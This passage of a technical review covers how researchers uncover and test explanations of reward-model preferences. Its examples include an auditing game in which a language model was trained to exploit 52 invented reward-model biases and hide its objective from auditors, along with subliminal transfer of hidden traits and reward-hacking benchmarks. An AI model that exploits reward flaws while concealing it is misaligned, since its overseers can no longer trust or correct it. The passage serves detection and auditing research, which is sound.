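Nobody knows all of Skywork-V2-8B's preferences, so the share that the search found can't be measured. Wang and colleagues instead measured recall on preferences they planted. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. A response with the planted attribute received a fixed bonus, and every response received random noise to stand in for the reward model's other preferences. The researchers then checked whether the explainer's first proposals included the planted attribute.

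The explainer often proposed the right attribute for the "Sure" openers, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This result may overstate its recall, because cheerful openers, headers and lists are among the first things anyone would mention about a chatbot's style, and the explainer may propose them whatever the scores are. Wang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't propose only attributes that separate high-scoring from low-scoring responses.

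A run with no bonus would show how much of the recall comes from the explainer's prior knowledge. Suppose the explainer proposes lists 80% of the time with the bonus and 70% without it. The scores account for only ten percentage points of the apparent recall. For a strange preference, such as one for naming a river, the rate without a bonus would be near zero, and recall could be far lower than the test suggests. Strange preferences do occur, as OpenAI found when it traced its models' goblin metaphors to a reward.

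The explainer uses the sampled responses as well as prior knowledge. It was most likely to propose a planted attribute when a good share of them had it and a good share did not. So its proposals seem to depend more on whether a familiar attribute varies across responses than on whether it tracks the score. Each point in these results rests on only ten trials. If the explainer succeeded in eight, the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

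The test also covers only the first proposals. In the full search, a real preference has to be proposed, survive several rounds of selection and pass validation. If the chances of passing each step were 80%, 70% and 80%, the search would find only about 45% of such preferences. But variation can also find preferences that nobody proposed at first, as it did with triple spacing. Only a test of the whole search would show which effect is larger.

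Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. That conclusion is reasonable for familiar biases. To check for unfamiliar ones, a developer should plant odd preferences, vary how common they are, and test whether the full search finds them. Arcuschin and colleagues tested a full search on planted biases and recovered 34 of 40, but those biases affected decisions about applicants, not rewards.

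### Starting from the reward signal's mistakes

A search can also begin with cases that the reward signal gets wrong. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this with LLM judges in *BiasScope*. They started from seven known biases and had a large "teacher" model rewrite the worse response in each pair to exploit one of them. When this fooled the judge, they asked it to explain its mistaken verdict in more depth. The teacher then read these explanations and named further biases, which became starting points for the next round.

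The judge's explanations don't need to be faithful here, because they only supply ideas for a later test. But that test was lenient. The teacher rewrote the worse responses in another benchmark to add a proposed bias, and Lai and colleagues accepted the bias if the judge's error rate rose at all. An edit with no effect would pass about half the time by chance. The teacher may also have polished the responses while rewriting them, which would let more false biases pass. The researchers ruled out added length and changed answers as causes of the higher error rate, but not general polish.

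Lai and colleagues accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. The judge with 48 was the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, barely better than guessing. They suggest that stronger models have fewer biases to find. However, almost any edit can change the verdicts of a judge that is nearly guessing, so the counts probably overstate how many real omissions the search uncovered.

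Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for failures without a list of attributes. They use the reward model's scores to steer a language model, as it writes, towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Retraining the reward model on these failures improved robustness by 35–45% on average. The search could expose preferences that no explainer would suggest, but it produces only examples, so someone still has to work out what the failures have in common.

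Running two different searches gives a rough estimate of how many preferences both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose one search finds 12 real preferences, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The second search found half of the preferences that the first found, so its 10 are probably about half of all the preferences, which puts the total near 20. Together, the searches found 16, leaving about 4 missing. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both searches find familiar preferences more easily than strange ones.

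### Auditing a model with 52 hidden preferences

Auditing games test recall on much stranger preferences. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes and partly repeats it. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and numbers with at least one decimal place. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

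Marks and colleagues reported that three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective. The fourth team's failure is informative because the audits took tens of researcher-hours, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

The teams audited a trained model, not a reward model, and no real reward model had these 52 biases. A reward model is easier to audit in one important way, because a developer can add chocolate to a recipe and see whether the score changes. The trained model gave no scores and had learned to conceal its aim. But its 52 preferences shared a theme that a team could identify without listing them all, so the success of three of the four teams doesn't mean that they found three-quarters of the biases.

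The replication used Llama 3.3 70B. After training, the model also exploited five biases that the researchers had left out of the later training stages, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective. It almost never confessed under automated questioning. The researchers then tried two indirect methods: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person description of a strangely behaving assistant. These had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original game, but both rates were close to zero in the replication.

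This difference may mean very little for the first method. The researchers took 100 samples, and a method that works 1.2% of the time would produce nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time. Luck is not a plausible explanation of the difference for the second method. A developer who relies on rare leaks should take many more than 100 samples before concluding there is nothing to find.

Looking inside the model was more promising. Using a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama, the researchers found a feature that was active when the model recommended a film, urged the user to vote, or added an unnecessary decimal place. But the feature was also active on chemistry and technology. The researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

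### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Kocher and colleagues searched the replicated model without asking it questions. Their method needs two versions of the model, from before and after training. It runs both on ordinary web text and compares the scores they give to every possible next token. At each of about 30,000 positions in the text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds which tokens appear most often across the lists.

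The top tokens from a single pass over unrelated text included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements. They related to at least a third of the 52 biases, or about 18. Several forms of "AI" also ranked near the top, which is a hint of the common theme.

The result still depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual passages produced colour words, which correspond to a bias about answers in Spanish, while maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. The top tokens from ordinary web text showed neither bias. Searching the tail of a model's predictions makes sampling much more efficient, but it still requires sampling the right kind of prompt.

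A token also identifies the subject of a preference but not the preference itself. You can't tell from "Kotlin" that the supposed bias is against nullable types, and "JavaScript" is a poor clue to a bias against semicolons. The researchers matched tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without the list would have to guess the preferences and test them.

The model had also been trained on documents that named each bias, so it is not surprising that words like "chocolate" became more likely. A policy trained against a reward model that favours chocolate would not have seen such documents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that this difference matters. The benchmark contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an automated investigator gets ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Models that had learned their behaviour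 from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of AuditBench runs. A current model might do better in that role. The best extra tool, which generates varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. But each tool also had gaps. When given summaries of another system's test conversations, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Adding a tool therefore does not guarantee finding more, so it is safer to run several searches separately and combine the results.

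### Preferences that reading the text does not reveal

All these searches depend on a preference leaving a trace that a reader could recognise. Work on subliminal learning casts doubt on this. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. A "teacher" model told to love cats, for example, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trains on them. The student can come to prefer cats, although the data contain only numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found that language models could not identify the animal by inspecting the data.

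*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) extended this to preference data. The judge was instructed to love a certain animal. The student, which had no preference for that animal, wrote all the number sequences, five for each prompt, and the judge only chose among them. The chosen sequence was the one whose probability rose most when the judge received its instructions, and the rejected sequence was the one whose probability rose least.

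For cats, training on these choices shifted the student's preference almost as much as training on a cat-loving model's own numbers (5.5 versus 6.5 on the paper's scale). Reversing the labels shifted the preference the other way. The effect was weakest for pandas. This design isolates the animal's influence by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, which an ordinary training run would not do.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that subtraction and used the judge's full score as the reward. Their students wrote numbers or invented syllables, and each student trained under a judge with one favourite animal. They measured the effect by comparing each student with a matching student whose judge had a different favourite. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, material and animals, excluded two, and found clear transfer in 17.

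The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations which animal the student named hardly changed. The result is more worrying for judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, because those traits did appear in the students' answers. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which suggests that developers can reduce the risk by not using a judge built on the same model as the policy.

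They also found how the scores carried the trait. With syllables, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal was associated with a slight preference for larger or smaller ones. An explainer could therefore correctly state "prefers larger numbers", and an edit would confirm it. No reader would conclude from this that the student will come to like elephants, so the explanation gives no warning of what the policy will learn, even though it doesn't leave out a feature of the text.

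Ordinary preference data can have similar effects. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select pairs from an existing dataset by how well they agree with an instruction such as "respond in Spanish". For each response, they calculate

shift = log P(response, given the instruction) − log P(response without it)

and they score a pair by the chosen response's shift minus the rejected one's. In their experiment, a model trained on the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The effect also carried over to models from other families.

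Their explanation is that almost every pair leans very slightly towards or away from any given behaviour. These leanings mostly cancel out in ordinary data but add up in a selected subset. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the selected pairs average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a single pair need not look odd. Together, their scores total about 55,000 standard deviations more than those of the same number of average pairs, whereas the total for a random subset of that size would typically differ by about 160. An explainer that reads a few pairs at a time has access to the small leanings but not to their total.

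A description might still reveal these preferences. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that searches for an instruction that would make a model behave as if it had trained on the data. It first adjusts a set of numbers that stand in for the instruction until they fit the data as well as possible. It then has the model put those numbers into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

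Of the 20 instructions recovered from number sequences written by teachers that loved a particular animal, 18 named the right animal, so the sequences did contain that information. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed instructions after reading examples and seeing how well its earlier attempts fitted, none of 20 named the right animal.

Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on preference pairs selected to teach a model either to flatter the user or to want to harm people. For almost every model they trained, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction that let an LLM auditor predict the trait. Instructions recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. Single attempts were less reliable. For example, one instruction from the flattery data mentions a friend with a film to recommend, and another describes someone who gives only compliments but is very judgemental about carbohydrates.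 A developer should therefore run the method several times and compare the results with those from random pairs.

SALVE also recovered animals from number data that barely changed the student's preferences. Two Llama models showed very little effect after standard training, but the same data did produce the preference under different training methods, for example when only the numbers that represent each token were adjusted. Whether a policy picks up a hidden preference can therefore depend on how the developer trains it, as well as on the data.

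## Checking an explanation against what training does

Editing a response shows how a reward model scores it, but developers also need to know what a policy will learn from those scores. The most direct test is to change the labels or the reward model as the explanation suggests, train, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. This takes far more resources than editing responses, and some of the clearest experiments retrain only the reward model, not a policy.

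### Flipping the labels that a feature picks out

Movva and colleagues tested an explanation by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which WIMHF's refusal feature was most active, then training a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. If training on these pairs makes a reward model favour unsafe answers, reversing more of their labels should make it safer.

Safety accuracy did rise, from 8.9% to 46.2%, while accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The original reward model's safety score was well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers rather than simply failing to learn about safety.

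Flipping a label removes a training signal that favours unsafe answers and adds one that favours refusing. Deleting the same 1,000 pairs would only remove the first signal, so it would show how much of the original fault came from those pairs.

The result is also better evidence for the feature than for its name, "refuses user's request", because the researchers selected pairs by the feature's activation. The feature is active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so at least 45% of the active pairs contain no explicit refusal. The 1,000 strongest cases, mostly justified refusals, are probably much clearer examples of refusal. Someone selecting pairs by the name alone might also have flipped pairs in which a model refused a harmless request, and so trained the reward model to favour needless refusals. A researcher could test the name by having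 a language model choose 1,000 pairs from the name alone and flipping those instead.

### Repairs guided by the words

In the repair that He and colleagues carried out, written statements did guide the changes. Their explainer described 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, and after testing and grouping the descriptions they kept six habits that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer:

- padding
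- polished language
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

GPT-4o then added one of these habits to the rejected response in existing preference pairs and left the chosen response alone. For example, it changed "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to make the sentence more assertive. The researchers discarded rewrites that were no longer clearly worse than the chosen response, and trained three reward models on the rest. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

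RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure how well a reward model resists superficial tricks and biases, and JudgeBench measures general accuracy. All scores are percentages.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
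| RM-Mistral | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so the explanations can account only for the rest. Their contribution is clearer on JudgeBiasBench, where targeted data beat ordinary data by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral. For Skywork, the targeted data made almost no difference. The published percentages are consistent with RewardHackBench having 967 items, in which case targeted data's advantage over ordinary data for Skywork was four items.

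General accuracy changed little. JudgeBench scores fell by 1.3 points for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork, and rose by 1.7 for FsfairX. Ordinary data lowered RM-Mistral's score even more, so the targeted edits probably didn't cause its drop.

Most of the six statements concern wording, but the targeted models did no better than the controls in RewardHackBench's style category. Their largest advantage, about six points for both FsfairX and RM-Mistral, was in resisting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), partly because ordinary data had made both models worse at it. The repair therefore produced useful training data, but it is weak evidence for any one statement. A more direct test would add each habit to new responses and check whether the repaired model still raises their scores. It should also check whether the model now penalises the habit where it helps, since a similar repair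 by Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected for lists.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Neither experiment trained a policy. OpenAI's April 2026 account of its models' goblin metaphors covers policies that millions of people used, but OpenAI started from the behaviour and traced it back to the reward.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for those words too. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

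Staff and users noticed a much bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. This time the investigators found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language and enjoys the strangeness of the world. The published excerpt mentions no creatures. OpenAI designed one of its training rewards to encourage this personality, so the intended description of that reward was something like "favours a playful, nerdy style". That description may well have been true, but it gave no reason to expect that the model would mention goblins rather than make puns.

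To find the cause, the investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Since the compared outputs were for the same task, this difference can't be explained by goblins appearing more often in tasks where every answer scores well.

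But a response with a goblin in it may also be more playful throughout. Replacing only the goblin with another image and scoring the response again would separate the effect of the goblin from that of the playfulness. If the score stayed the same, the reward favoured playfulness, and the policy was just using goblins to be playful. The comparison also depended on knowing which words to look for, which the investigators knew only because people had already noticed the habit.

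OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature mentions rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of responses with the instructions, they might have gone from 0.02% to 0.06% without. We would expect this pattern if training made creatures more likely everywhere instead of tying them to one personality.

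Later training can strengthen the habit, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for it or its successors to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's example data, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but only because users could no longer select Nerdy, so the drop doesn't test the explanation. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. A model trained without the reward or the contaminated examples would test the explanation, but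 OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

### Why a correct explanation can mispredict training

A reward has little effect on something the policy almost never does. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / λ)

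An attribute that has zero probability before training stays at zero, however large the reward. With λ at 0.2, a 1-point reward can raise an attribute from 1% of responses to 60%, but it would raise an attribute found in one response in a million to only about 0.015%. Real training may not achieve even that increase, because if the policy writes 100,000 responses during training, there is a 90% chance that none of them has the attribute and the policy never receives the reward for it. "Prefers triple spacing" could therefore be a faithful explanation of a reward model even if that preference has no effect on what a policy learns.

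Bhalla and colleagues planted habits in a model, including one of mentioning goblins in its answers. The starting model did not show some of these habits at all, so before training on preferences, the researchers added the habit they were planting to 5% of the examples that the model learned to imitate. They then added preference pairs that favoured the habit for 5% of prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its responses to one set of test prompts.

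The training algorithm can also produce a change that nobody preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It can do this while both probabilities fall. Here is an invented example in which the annotator prefers "No" to "Never":

| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 50% | 30% |
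| Never (rejected) | 40% | 5% |
| Yes | 5% | 60% |
| Anything else | 5% | 5% |

Before training, the policy was slightly more likely to answer "No" than "Never". After training, it is six times as likely to answer "No" as "Never", so it has learned the preference, but it now usually answers "Yes".

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found this effect with refusals. For more than 70% of the unsafe prompts used in training, both the preferred and the less preferred response were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new prompts were similar. Someone could have accurately described which refusals the labels favoured and still not have predicted that the models would refuse less.

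A policy can also generalize what it learns to behaviour that the preferences didn't cover, as it did with the goblins. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this for 49 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its models. For each value, they collected 4,000 preference pairs in which one response showed the value more clearly, and used DPO to train a separate copy of each of four models on those pairs. They tested each copy on 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict, to see how training on one value changed the model's support for the others. They repeated the experiment with models trained to imitate examples of each value.

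The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one value would change the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing examples of the behaviour worked much better. The best methods compared the model's internal activity while it applied each value, and reached 0.45, where the highest possible score for this kind of comparison was 0.89.

These results show that a short description is little help in predicting how a preference will spread, at least when a program compares descriptions by their meaning. A language model that read the descriptions and reasoned about the consequences might predict this better.

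### Forecasting behaviour from the data

Bhalla and colleagues came closest to forecasting what a policy would learn from a real preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside a Llama 3.1 8B model and grouped related features. For each group, they calculated how much more active it was in chosen responses than in rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. They used this to forecast how the model's own responses would change. They then trained the model with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared its responses before and after.

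The forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9) for features across the whole dataset, but 58% for changes expected only on particular kinds of prompt. The narrower forecasts are harder partly because a typical kind of prompt makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method also gave warnings that people could act on. It found that Dolci often favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model became less safe on standard tests. It also forecast four behaviours on particular kinds of prompt, all of which increased after training: sycophantic answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and extra links, most of them invented, in answers on sensitive topics.

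This is strong evidence that preference data can predict a policy's behaviour, but the numerical forecasts came from features, not from their worded descriptions. GPT-5-mini named the features, and the researchers checked the names by reading examples. The researchers chose to report some of the most striking cases, so the four successes don't show how often a worded forecast would be right. The main comparison also used prompts from Dolci itself, so it could not show whether behaviour spread to unrelated prompts.

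The researchers tried to prevent the four forecast behaviours, but only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. They removed the questionable fan fiction from the preference data by searching for suspicious phrases, but training still increased the behaviour somewhat. The search may have missed some examples, or the model may have learned the behaviour from other fan fiction. Training barely changed the model's scores on general sycophancy tests, so its sycophancy about physics seems not to have spread much. A developer could not tell from the two descriptions which preference was likely to spread.

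*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also predicts unintended behaviour before training, using a model's internal representation of the data. It makes predictions for a whole dataset and can't identify which examples are responsible.

Another way to preview training is to put a description of the data into a model's prompt. Hu and colleagues did this with instructions that SALVE recovered from number sequences. With a recovered instruction in its prompt, the model named the hidden favourite animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and 5% with the default one. This preview requires no retraining, but it can overstate the effect of training, since some of the recovered preferences barely appeared after standard training.

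Reading the data does not guarantee a good forecast either. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect discovered only after the model's release. They built an automated search for more cases and found 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One consists of ordinary questions and answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

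Machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would be right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86%. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

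The search favoured datasets with surprising effects by design, so ordinary data should be easier to forecast. The datasets also contain examples to imitate, not preferences. But the participants could read all 150 or so examples in a dataset, far more information than a one-line explanation provides. A developer could reasonably ask a strong language model, as well as human experts, for forecasts and then test the behaviours the model names.

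### Testing a forecast with a trial run

To establish that a preference in the data causes a behaviour, someone has to remove the preference and train the model again. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had released all of its training data. The researchers started with unintended behaviours, traced them to patterns in the data, and removed data to check whether those patterns were the causes. The causes were often simple, such as a correlation that nobody had noticed.

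The same test works for a forecast. Suppose an explainer reports that a reward signal rewards headings. Before training, the developer should write down how much more often they expect the policy to use headings, and on which prompts. They can then train one small policy on the original signal and another on a version that no longer rewards headings. If both policies use more headings, something other than that reward is responsible. The test prompts should include some on which the reward never applies, because mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread to prompts of that kind.

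One run of each is not enough, because some of Ye and colleagues' datasets did not produce the same side effect when the researchers trained on them a second time.
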